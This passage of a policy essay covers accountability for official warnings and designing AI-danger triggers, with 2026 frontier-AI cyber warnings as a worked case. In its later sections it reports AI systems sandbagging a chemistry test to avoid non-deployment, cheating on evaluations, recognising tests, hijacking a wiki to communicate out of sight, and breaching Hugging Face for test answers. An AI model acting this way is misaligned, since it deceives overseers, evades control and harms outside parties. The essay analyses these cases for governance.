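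Imperiale and Vanclay think the scientists were treated too leniently. They blame the acquittals on inadequate regulations and accuse some of the experts of sycophancy. Many other academics sympathised with the scientists. The final ruling doesn't settle whether the experts behaved well, but it distinguishes advisers who give an honest scientific opinion from an official who tells people they are safe, and only the official was punished.

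It is less clear whether punishing reassurance makes the public safer. It discourages baseless comfort like De Bernardinis's, but an agency must sometimes tell people that a rumour is false or that a danger has passed, and an official who fears prison may refuse to. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, Italian officials passed on a warning of possible further shocks in Garfagnana, in Tuscany. Thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors, and no strong earthquake came. One night is weak evidence, and the officials may have acted on the science alone, but people who had just seen colleagues convicted for reassuring the public could be expected to act this way. A safer rule would penalise officials whose public assurances contradict the evidence they have received, and protect those who give an honest probability and the reasons for it.

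### What reviews have changed

Reviews can examine judgements that courts won't review, and they don't have to find anyone at fault. The National Weather Service writes "service assessments" of its own performance after some major disasters. Its assessment of the 2011 Joplin tornado found that residents often looked for further confirmation before they sheltered, and recommended warnings that made the most dangerous storms stand out. In 2012 five offices in Kansas and Missouri began testing warnings that described the likely damage, and the agency later extended them to the rest of the country. It didn't need new legislation or another body's consent to do this.

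WHO's reviews have a more mixed record. Reviewers of the 2009 influenza response criticised WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret, and it published the members' names when it convened its next Emergency Committee, on the MERS virus, in 2013. The same reviewers proposed a $100 million emergency fund, but governments approved a fund only in 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands of people in West Africa.

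The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by two former heads of government, reported on COVID-19 in May 2021. It concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency at the committee's first meeting, on 22 January 2020, a week before it did. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval, but the 2024 amendments to the IHR left most of the limits on disclosure in place.

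In all three cases, the agency made the changes within its own control, but reforms that needed money or power from governments came late or not at all. This was partly because the governments were also at fault, and states that benefit from WHO's silence can vote on whether to end it.

A law can also schedule reviews in advance, so they don't depend on a disaster. The regulation that created the ESRB required the Commission to review the board after its first few years. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2014) found that the board had issued seven public recommendations and no public warnings. Legislators had expected warnings to come first, followed by recommendations only if necessary. The Commission suggested that the board preferred recommendations because they state the solution along with the problem and oblige the addressee to act or explain why it hasn't.

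The reviewers couldn't say whether the board had warned in time. It had started work in the middle of a crisis, when many of the dangers were already materialising, and respondents to the consultation found its timeliness hard to assess. According to a footnote, the report would "obviously" not mention any confidential warnings, so even the official review didn't show whether there had been any. Reviewers of a future AI agency should be free to publish how many confidential warnings it gave and how long each took to issue.

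### Targets, hearings and signatures

Routine reporting should catch problems before a disaster exposes them. The simplest form is reporting against numerical targets. The Weather Service's published goals for tornado warnings showed that the agency was usually meeting only its false-alarm goal, but publishing them didn't correct the imbalance.

Hearings depend on legislators' interest. The chair of FSOC, the American council of financial regulators, must testify to Congress every year, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the required hearings haven't always taken place. When they do, the chair can use them for purposes other than accountability. In *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, his testimony on the council's 2025 report, Bessent began by thanking the council's members for "advancing the President's bold vision for a better America". The EU usefully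 adds private meetings to public hearings. The ESRB's chair attends a public hearing in the European Parliament at least once a year and meets leading members of its economic committee behind closed doors at least twice a year. Those members can ask about dangers that the board won't discuss in public, though voters can't know whether they did.

The signed statements that FSOC's voting members must send to Congress look more demanding, because each member has to either vouch for current efforts or say what else is needed.

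The statements for 2011, 2012, 2024 and 2025 show how members deal with the requirement in practice. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Member Statement* (2011), the first of them, is a single text with eight signatories. They chose the second option and declared that "additional actions" were needed. These amounted to four things:

- The issues and recommendations in the council's annual report should be "fully addressed".
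- The council should keep improving how it monitors and responds to threats.
- The council and its member agencies should keep implementing the laws they administer.
- They should use their powers so that private firms manage risk soundly.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Member Statement* (2012) repeats the text. The council's *2024 Annual Report* has nearly the same wording, with ten signatories. The main change is that it omits the statutory phrase "all reasonable steps". The *2025 Annual Report* reprints the 2024 statement word for word, with nine signatories.

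The two reports behind that identical statement are quite different. The 2024 report, under President Biden's Treasury Secretary, identified vulnerabilities in 14 areas, including climate-related financial risk. The 2025 report, under President Trump's, has no section on climate. It makes recommendations in four areas and lists others only for monitoring. In its opening letter, Bessent argues that watching for vulnerabilities isn't enough, because financial stability also depends on economic growth, which regulation can hold back. Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, signed both statements. They don't show whether he changed his mind, disagreed with either report or regarded the text as a formality.

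None of the four statements certifies that all is well, and members may settle real disagreements while negotiating the report. But Congress learns almost nothing about any member's doubts from a statement that fits two such different reports. The statute lets members answer by pointing to the joint report, and a regulator who wrote a separate paragraph would stand out. Legislators could change this by asking each member to name, in their own words, the danger they think the council is handling worst, though some would still give a bland answer.

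### Hurricane Dorian

Accountability can also be turned against an official who was right. On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the south-eastern United States, President Trump tweeted that several states, including Alabama, would probably be hit harder than expected. About twenty minutes later, according to Gustafson (2019), in *Request for Information Pursuant to the Inspector General Act of 1978*, the Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would feel no effects from the storm. The forecasters were answering calls from the local community, according to a memo from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2022), which runs the Weather Service.

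The pressure came afterwards, at about 2.30 am on 6 September, when the Commerce Department's chief of staff told NOAA's communications director that "there are jobs on the line", Courthouse News reports. That day NOAA rebuked the Birmingham office in an unsigned statement. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020) traced the statement to a request from the White House's acting chief of staff.

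The inspector general warned that the rebuke could have a "chilling effect" on forecasters' future safety messages, as quoted by CNN (2020). She also accused the department of delaying and thwarting the full publication of her report, which the department denied, according to Government Executive's *IG* (2020).

A second inquiry began after four people complained under NOAA's scientific-integrity policy. An outside panel found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director had broken the policy intentionally, knowingly or with reckless disregard. In comments released by NOAA (2022), Jacobs objected that the policy required proof of intent to get around the scientific process, and that the panel had applied a lower standard. NOAA accepted the findings. AIP reports that nobody had recommended punishing Jacobs, however, and that the agency's acting chief scientist,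 one of the four complainants, regretted this.

In July 2025 NOAA put two officials who had been involved in the inquiry on leave, and said the reasons were unrelated to it. That October the Senate confirmed Jacobs as the agency's permanent head. Whatever the reasons for these decisions, an ambitious official could reasonably conclude that yielding to the White House would do little lasting harm to their career.

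The Birmingham office didn't need anyone's permission to publish, so people in Alabama had an accurate forecast within minutes. When the department intervened five days later, it could still embarrass the forecasters, but the public already had the forecast.

### Dismissals and investigations since 2025

Pressure on American officials has since become more open. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. He said, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. Later that month the administration removed Susan Monarez as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. She testified that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance and to dismiss career scientists. Kennedy disputed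 her account. Neither official lost her job for issuing a formal warning, but both led agencies that have to report unwelcome facts.

Congress has also applied pressure. Anthony Fauci, who ran the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for nearly forty years, repeatedly invoked his constitutional right not to answer when a Senate committee questioned him about the COVID-19 pandemic in July 2026. The Republican majority voted to hold him in contempt, and the committee's chair referred the case to the Justice Department.

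Battiston and Sitia (2026), in *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition*, argue that such treatment will keep the best experts from advising governments in the next crisis. They accept that legislators should investigate the origins of the virus and the decisions made during the pandemic. But they object that the committee treated revised advice as a sign of guilt and blamed one adviser for choices that elected officials had made. Their opinion piece doesn't identify any expert who has refused to serve. The concern is still reasonable, because an agency that can't safely correct itself will be slower to issue an early warning that it may have to withdraw.

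### What protects the person who warns

A fixed term helps only if the law also restricts dismissal. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics had a four-year term, but the statute adds "unless sooner removed". If the term is renewable, officials may also avoid offending whoever decides on their reappointment. The COVID-19 panel therefore wanted WHO's Director-General to serve a single seven-year term, but governments kept the existing five-year term, renewable once.

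A fixed term also offers no protection when a seat is empty or its occupant is temporary. FSOC has one independent member, an insurance expert with a six-year term and no agency to run. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2025), its chair thanked that member for his service in September 2025, and nobody signed the December statement in his place. Three of the nine signers were acting heads of their agencies. Budget cuts can also put pressure on an agency without anyone being dismissed. The council approved $14.8 million for fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury (2024). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that it approved only $9.3 million for 2027. The cut could reflect savings or different priorities, and an outsider can't easily distinguish either from a penalty.

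A right to publish is harder to undermine. The law on the Office of Financial Research bars other officials from requiring its director to get their approval before submitting testimony to Congress. The director must state that the views are the director's own and not necessarily the President's. The director could still lose the job afterwards, but Congress would already have the testimony. The US center that tests AI models has no comparable right.

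Scientific-integrity policies let officials file complaints, and the resulting investigations can establish what happened, as in the Dorian case. Their weakness is that the executive usually writes them. In May 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to undo changes made to these policies under President Biden and to put a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. An integrity rule in a statute, with an investigator from outside the agency and a stated penalty, would be harder to weaken. Outside investigators also need protection from dismissal. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but didn't reinstate them.

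| Tool or pressure | What it punishes | What a cautious official is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| American negligence suit | Failing to send a warning already found to be due | Avoid recording a finding |
| Criminal trial, as in L'Aquila | Unfounded public reassurance | Avoid telling anyone that they are safe |
| Target for false alarms alone | Needless warnings | Warn later and less often |
| Review after a disaster | Usually silence or delay | Warn earlier, at least while people remember the disaster |
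| Joint signed statement | Very little | Sign the agreed text |
| Threats from political superiors | Unwelcome warnings, including correct ones | Wait for permission |
| Right to publish without clearance | Nothing; it protects the warner | Speak sooner and in plainer terms |

None of these tools reliably punishes silence when no disaster follows. An agency may ignore a one-in-ten danger several times, be lucky each time, and never face an inquiry. To find such cases, reviewers would need a record of each time the agency considered a warning and decided against it. Britain comes closest to this, because the Bank of England must publish a record of each meeting of its Financial Policy Committee within six weeks, with the decisions and a summary of the discussion, although it may hold back sensitive parts. If an AI agency also had to record the probability it assigned to each danger, reviewers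 could later check a series of decisions not to warn, as they already check a forecaster's warnings.

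## A worked case: financial-stability warnings about frontier AI in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) issued a formal warning about AI, Warning ESRB/2026/3, under its duty to warn of threats to the financial system. Legislators wrote that duty in 2010 with banks and markets in mind. The warning shows that such a duty can also cover dangers from a technology that no financial authority supervises.

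### From a quarterly rating to a warning

The ESRB's General Board assesses risks every quarter. In March it rated systemic cyber risk, the risk that cyberattacks disrupt the whole financial system, as "elevated". In June it raised the rating to "severe", according to the ESRB's press release announcing the warning, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

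| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The ESRB rates systemic cyber risk "elevated" |
| April | Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability |
| 15 May | The British Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority tell firms to prepare for such models |
| 25 June | The ESRB, having raised its rating to "severe", adopts the warning |
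| 7 July | The ESRB announces the warning; the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Bank of England also speak out |
| 16 July | The EU's Official Journal prints the warning |
| 31 October | Large euro-area banks owe the ECB their action plans |

The board adopted the warning eight to twelve weeks after the April release, and the public learned of it twelve days later. Much of the wait was probably due to the assessment schedule, since the March assessment came before the release and the next one was due in June.

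British authorities spoke before the ESRB did. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, described major cybersecurity risks from Mythos. In the joint statement of 15 May, the authorities told firms that the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". No statute appears to have required the statement, which came 41 days before the ESRB adopted its warning.

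### The legal basis and the definition

In the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), the General Board cites Articles 3(2)(c) and 16 of the ESRB's founding regulation, which cover issuing warnings, and Article 18, which covers making them public. It doesn't cite Article 17, which contains the act-or-explain rule. It calls the risks "significant", the word that triggers its duty to warn, but gives no test for significance. The press release doesn't explain what separates "severe" from "elevated" either. Outsiders therefore know that the board judged the risks significant, but not how much evidence it needed to do so.

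The board defined frontier AI models as advanced general-purpose models "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". The definition has no threshold for the computing power used in training, unlike the EU AI Act, which uses one to presume that a model belongs in its strictest class. A fairly small model that is good at finding software flaws would meet the ESRB's definition, and size alone would not be enough. This focus on cyber capability suits a warning about hacking. "Materially" is vague, but that matters little here because no company takes on an obligation when its model fits the definition.

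### Evidence from a British test

The ESRB has no power to demand data from AI developers, so it relied on what others had published. It set out the evidence in a separate note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

The main measurement comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. In its test, "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average. Within months, the newest models could complete all 32 on the same budget. An EU body thus based a formal warning partly on results from a foreign institute that had no legal duty to publish them.

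In the note, the ESRB concedes that data on the models' real-world performance are limited, but considers the available evidence consistent. It writes that the models "are reported to be" highly capable and able to carry out fully automated attacks, and adds in a footnote that this doesn't mean the whole chain of attack is autonomous. In the warning, the board omits both qualifications and states the same capabilities as fact.

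In its *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee read the British results more cautiously. It noted that the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank. The committee also cited a finding by METR, a group that tests AI models, that developers' most advanced internal agents could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission but couldn't do so robustly. It still told firms not to count on these limits lasting, because recent progress had outpaced many experts' expectations.

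There is strong evidence that frontier AI suddenly got better at finding and exploiting flaws, but in July there was much weaker evidence that it could attack well-defended targets unaided. The ESRB had good reason to warn, because waiting for proof of such attacks could have been a serious mistake. However, it should have kept the qualifications in the document that ministers were most likely to read.

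### More flaws, less time and few suppliers

Most of the ESRB's argument holds even if AI models can't attack a bank unaided. It begins with how companies repair software. Someone who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to produce a patch. Even after the flaw becomes public, attackers need a working way to exploit it, which used to take experts days or weeks to develop. According to the ESRB, frontier models can develop one in minutes or hours. They can also study a new patch to work out which flaw it repairs, then attack organisations that haven't installed it yet.

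Banks would also have far more patches to install. The Bank of England gives some early figures, most of them from companies using the models to improve their own software:

- Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.
- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported 26 vulnerabilities in its May update, compared with a usual monthly figure of fewer than five.
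- Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May, but had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it.

A bank that receives twenty urgent patches instead of one has to either test them properly and leave known flaws open, or install them quickly with little testing and perhaps cause an outage itself. In July 2024, for example, a failure involving the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world and cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more. Many banks also use the same software and cloud providers, so one flaw could affect several of them at once.

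Finally, the ESRB argues that defenders need access to the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do, but the only prominent developer based in the EU is Mistral, in France. The ESRB says early access went mainly to American institutions and later to some in the EU, though not in every member state. By July Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing American export controls. The board worries that a foreign government could use access as leverage, and that small banks will fall behind large ones that can afford the tools and specialists.

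The same models also help defenders, as Mozilla's repairs show. The ESRB thinks defenders will probably gain more in the long run, but expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. The Bank's committee is less sure, and thinks the balance depends on how fast models improve, how soon criminals obtain them and how quickly firms speed up their repairs. It suggests that defenders may have had easier access than attackers in July, because developers restricted the best models and running them was expensive.

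The committee expected that advantage to be temporary. It cited evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. On that estimate, open-weight models would match April's best closed models between August and December. The ESRB's public warning on 7 July therefore gave banks roughly one to five months of lead time before criminals could easily get such a model, which is very little for an institution with old software and long testing procedures.

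The ESRB's note describes three scenarios. In the mildest, criminals rob small banks and ruin several cryptocurrency firms without destabilising the financial system. The ESRB itself gave no date and assigned no probability to any scenario, so the warning's accuracy will be hard to judge later.

### A request without a deadline

The ESRB addressed the warning to all EU institutions and member states, according to its list of warnings. It asked financial authorities to reflect the risk in their supervision and to make sure banks' boards take responsibility for it. The authorities could do this under existing law, mainly the EU's 2022 regulation on digital resilience in finance. The warning sets no deadline, and nobody has to report back. With so many addressees, it would also be hard to tell which had failed to respond.

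The board committed to reassessing the danger every quarter and considering further action. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have issued a recommendation, which would have triggered the act-or-explain rule.

The ECB, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, made a much firmer request. On 7 July the chair of its supervisory board, Claudia Buch, wrote to the chief executives of 110 banks, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, which cites the Financial Times. Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and a timetable. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a blog on financial regulation, supervisors will monitor each bank's progress, and the ECB will compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on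 IT risk from September to February 2027, which presumably frees staff for the new work but delays the routine data.

The ESRB's warning shouldn't be credited with these plans, because the warning itself, adopted on 25 June, already mentions the ECB's request as one of several initiatives under way. The two bodies evidently coordinated, and the ECB could have written the same letter without any warning. The warning may have mattered more where the ECB doesn't supervise the banks. In the Riksbank's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (2026), Sweden's central bank and financial supervisor urged Swedish institutions to prioritise these risks. They did so within hours of the announcement, but both sit on the ESRB's General Board and so knew about the warning in advance.

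Later reports show that the concern persisted, but give little evidence of whether banks became safer. In the autumn the three European supervisory authorities listed emerging technologies among the financial system's main vulnerabilities, according to the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats and private credit* (2026). Walker's *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026) reported on 20 November that the ECB's latest review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders. That figure describes the size of the problem, but to judge the warning's effect, researchers would need comparable reviews from before and after it, and would still have to separate its influence from that of the ECB's letter.

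In early December people were still pressing the authorities to do more. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) describes calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies. Five weeks after the October deadline, the ECB does not seem to have published its comparison of the banks' plans.

### The Bank of England in July and November

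The first of the two reports that the Bank of England's committee must publish in 2026 came out on the same day as the ESRB's warning, and it used data up to 25 June, the day the ESRB adopted that warning. It was partly luck that a duty to report on a schedule and a duty to warn after a finding produced public statements at the same time. If Anthropic had released Mythos in late July, the committee's next scheduled report would have been four months away, although the joint statement in May shows that the Bank doesn't wait for its reports when it thinks a danger is urgent.

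The July report says that frontier AI had brought a "significant increase" in cyber and operational risks to financial stability, and sets out three scenarios. In the best case, defenders stay ahead but have to patch continuously. In the middle case, large firms cope, but an attack or shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts many other firms. In the worst case, unrepaired flaws accumulate and disruption spreads through payments and trading. The committee gave no probabilities but named the conditions that would lead to each outcome, so readers can track which way events are moving more easily than they can with the ESRB's warning.

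Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created to monitor risks that cross borders. He repeated the message in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers published on 31 August, calling cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*.

By the Bank of England's next report, on 26 November, the committee had moved from describing the danger to planning tests. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of how firms cope with cyberattacks, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank also planned a December exercise in which authorities would practise handling several AI-related incidents at once. In July it had started a forum where banks with access to advanced models share information with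 regulators and the national cyber security agency. Of the firms that responded to a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The regulators are consulting until 26 February 2027 on guidance that explains existing requirements and adds no new rules.

The November report also covered the risks from autonomous AI and from the debt behind the AI boom. In July the committee had said that trading firms used autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and similar low-risk work, and that Bank staff were studying its use in payments and trading. In November it warned that many AI agents reacting to the same information could amplify market swings and cash shortages, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale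 and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones story, gives the Bank's estimate that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total.

### Where the financial mandate ends

Neither the ESRB nor the Bank needed a new law to issue these statements. Their mandates cover threats to financial stability from any source, so within weeks they could take up a danger that a closed list drawn up in 2010 would almost certainly have omitted. It is less clear that the ESRB acted because its duty is worded as "shall". British authorities issued their May statement without any such duty, and the ECB acted through its ordinary supervision. All of these bodies already had expert staff, regular risk assessments and authority over banks, which may explain their actions better than the wording of the ESRB's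 duty does.

The same mandates limited what they could say and to whom. According to the ESRB, the newly found flaws affect operating systems and software that almost every organisation uses. A hospital running that software faces much the same danger as a bank, but the ESRB has no authority over hospitals and told their regulators nothing specific. It wrote that an effective response would need AI developers, software companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source code, yet it could formally address only EU institutions, member states and public authorities.

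The warning omits dangers with no clear route into finance. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developer's control, could do enormous harm before it disrupted a payment system. The ESRB might then have to warn about the effects on banks, but its duty gives it no reason to look for such a model beforehand.

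## Drafting and testing a trigger for AI

The ESRB could warn about frontier AI in 2026 because hacking threatens banks. An agency that also covered weapons, loss of control and other dangers with no direct link to finance would need its own trigger. The obvious candidates are the amount of computing used to train a model, its scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, serious incidents, and a vote by experts.

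### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, that computers perform to train a model. The EU AI Act, as printed on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations.

A developer can estimate the number of operations used in training before training starts. The estimate is 6 times the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

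Developers can calculate training compute before a model exists, so a compute threshold can trigger a duty that early. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will.

The developer also holds the data on how much compute a model used. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from public information up to about mid-2025 that 33 models had passed the threshold, and couldn't rule out another 22. Where developers publish too little, it infers compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

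A developer can also stay below a training-compute threshold without deceiving anyone. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more computing when people use the model. A capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts. None of the current thresholds counts the computing done when a model is used.

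Some specialised models may be dangerous even when small. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still place the model under the stricter rules by a separate decision.

Meanwhile, more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so, despite urging from experts and governments. An agency can reasonably use compute to choose which models to examine, but compute is a poor reason to issue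 a warning because it measures the size of a training run rather than what the model can do.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

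A drafter would have to decide how often a model must complete an attack to set off the trigger. A trigger that required one complete attack would have gone off in April 2026, but one that required success in most attempts would not have gone off until May, when a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The number of test attempts also matters, because an attacker can keep trying after a failure. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, a tester who runs the attack once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one who runs it three times still has a 34% chance of seeing only failures (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

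The token budget also affects the score. The institute let the model process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit, so a developer that wanted a low score could stop the test sooner. But a high score may exaggerate the danger, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

Harder tests will help only for a while. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the model got top marks on many of the tests with the most objective scoring. Anthropic therefore relied more on trends and on its staff's impressions, which it calls "inherently subjective". It also found mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model.

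The same document discusses a threshold that a model meets if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos did not meet it, but admitted that on a very literal reading Mythos and many other models already did, because they make such teams more productive in general. The company expects to revise the wording, which would be harder if a legislature had copied it into a statute.

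Models may also behave differently because someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and four other researchers gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act on that knowledge, but in an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that year, OpenAI's o3 came across a document suggesting that a model with a high chemistry score would not go into use, and it then got some answers wrong on purpose. The researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model, so we can't tell from it how often this happens in ordinary tests. But the scenario closely resembles a warning trigger, because in both cases a high score has unwelcome consequences.

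Cheating can inflate scores. METR reported in 2026, as quoted by LawAI, that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". A model that copies the answer gets credit for a skill it may not have. An agency would therefore need to read records of how a model reached its score. A low score alone should never establish that a model is safe.

### Incidents and experts

A trigger based on incidents requires no forecast, but it is also the latest trigger because something has already gone wrong. The law's definition of an incident can delay it further. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face because the breach injured nobody and happened during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes.

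In the EU, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice that OpenAI signed allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out two gaps: there is no obvious deadline when a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm, and the duty starts only when a model goes on the market.

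The wiki case also shows that a developer may not hold the relevant data. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German website for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there to communicate with one another. Outside researchers found the messages. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, by which time its leaders had known for weeks. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and a penalty for late reporting gives it some reason not to look closely.

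Experts can weigh all this evidence, including kinds that no drafter thought of. The EU's Scientific Panel can already send an alert when it suspects a danger. But experts depend on others for the facts. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced its own panel's assessment of the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed its role. Without lobbying any members, a company can influence such a vote by choosing what to show them.

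| Trigger | What it measures | How early it can go off | Who holds the data | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training run | Before training ends | Developer | Build on smaller models, or use more computing after training |
| Capability test | Performance on a set task | After training, ideally before release | Developer and invited testers | Run fewer or shorter attempts; the model itself may underperform |
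| Serious incident | Harm or misbehaviour that has occurred | After the event | Developer, victim or outside researchers | Avoid looking, or read the definition narrowly |
| Expert vote | Overall judgement of the danger | Once the experts have evidence and can meet | Mostly the developer | Withhold evidence or lobby members |

### A draft questionnaire

The draft below follows the pattern of Annex 2 to the IHR, in which two yes answers oblige a state to notify WHO. It is only an illustration, and comes from no existing law or bill. A developer would answer these questions about any capability or behaviour it observed in a model, whether or not it had released the model:

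1. Is the capability or behaviour new?
2. Could the harm be severe?
3. Could it spread beyond the developer?
4. Do others need to act now?

If at least two answers are yes, the developer must notify the agency within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when any employee first observes the facts, rather than after an assessment as under the IHR. The agency may answer the questions itself from outside evidence and ask the developer to respond.

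After receiving a notification, the agency would decide whether to warn the public. It would compare the likely harm with the burden of precautions, and consider whether the people it warned could do anything useful and whether publication would help an attacker. It would record its reasons even if it decided not to issue a warning.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. That wider use began on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic does not say when it learned this.

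Some American officials knew about Anthropic's new model before the public did. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the company briefed senior officials before it launched its programme to secure important software. They included staff at the federal cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department's AI center, according to Defense One (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it generally. It gave access to about 50 partner organisations and later added about 150 more.

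The answers to the first two questions were yes once the tests had succeeded, because the capability was new and flaws in operating systems could cause severe harm. Notification was therefore due during the six weeks between 24 February and 7 April. The other answers were probably also yes by then, because the same software runs in hospitals, banks and governments, and its makers needed to start repairing it.

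The answer to the second question depends on the word "could". If the question had asked whether severe harm was likely, Anthropic could have answered no and cited its conclusion, in the same system card, that catastrophic risks "remain low". It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it made the model generally available.

A public warning was due by 7 April. By then the announcement had removed any reason for secrecy about the model's abilities, and a general warning to prepare for many urgent repairs would not have revealed any particular flaw. The burden of preparing was small compared with the possible loss. Britain's AI Security Institute advised organisations to install updates and control access, but it did so in a blog post about its tests. The British financial authorities told firms to prepare on 15 May, 38 days after the announcement,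 and the ESRB's warning became public after 91 days. Neither was addressed to hospitals. An agency using the draft could have warned all these organisations in April, although it might not have persuaded them to do more than they did.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data that developers share. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

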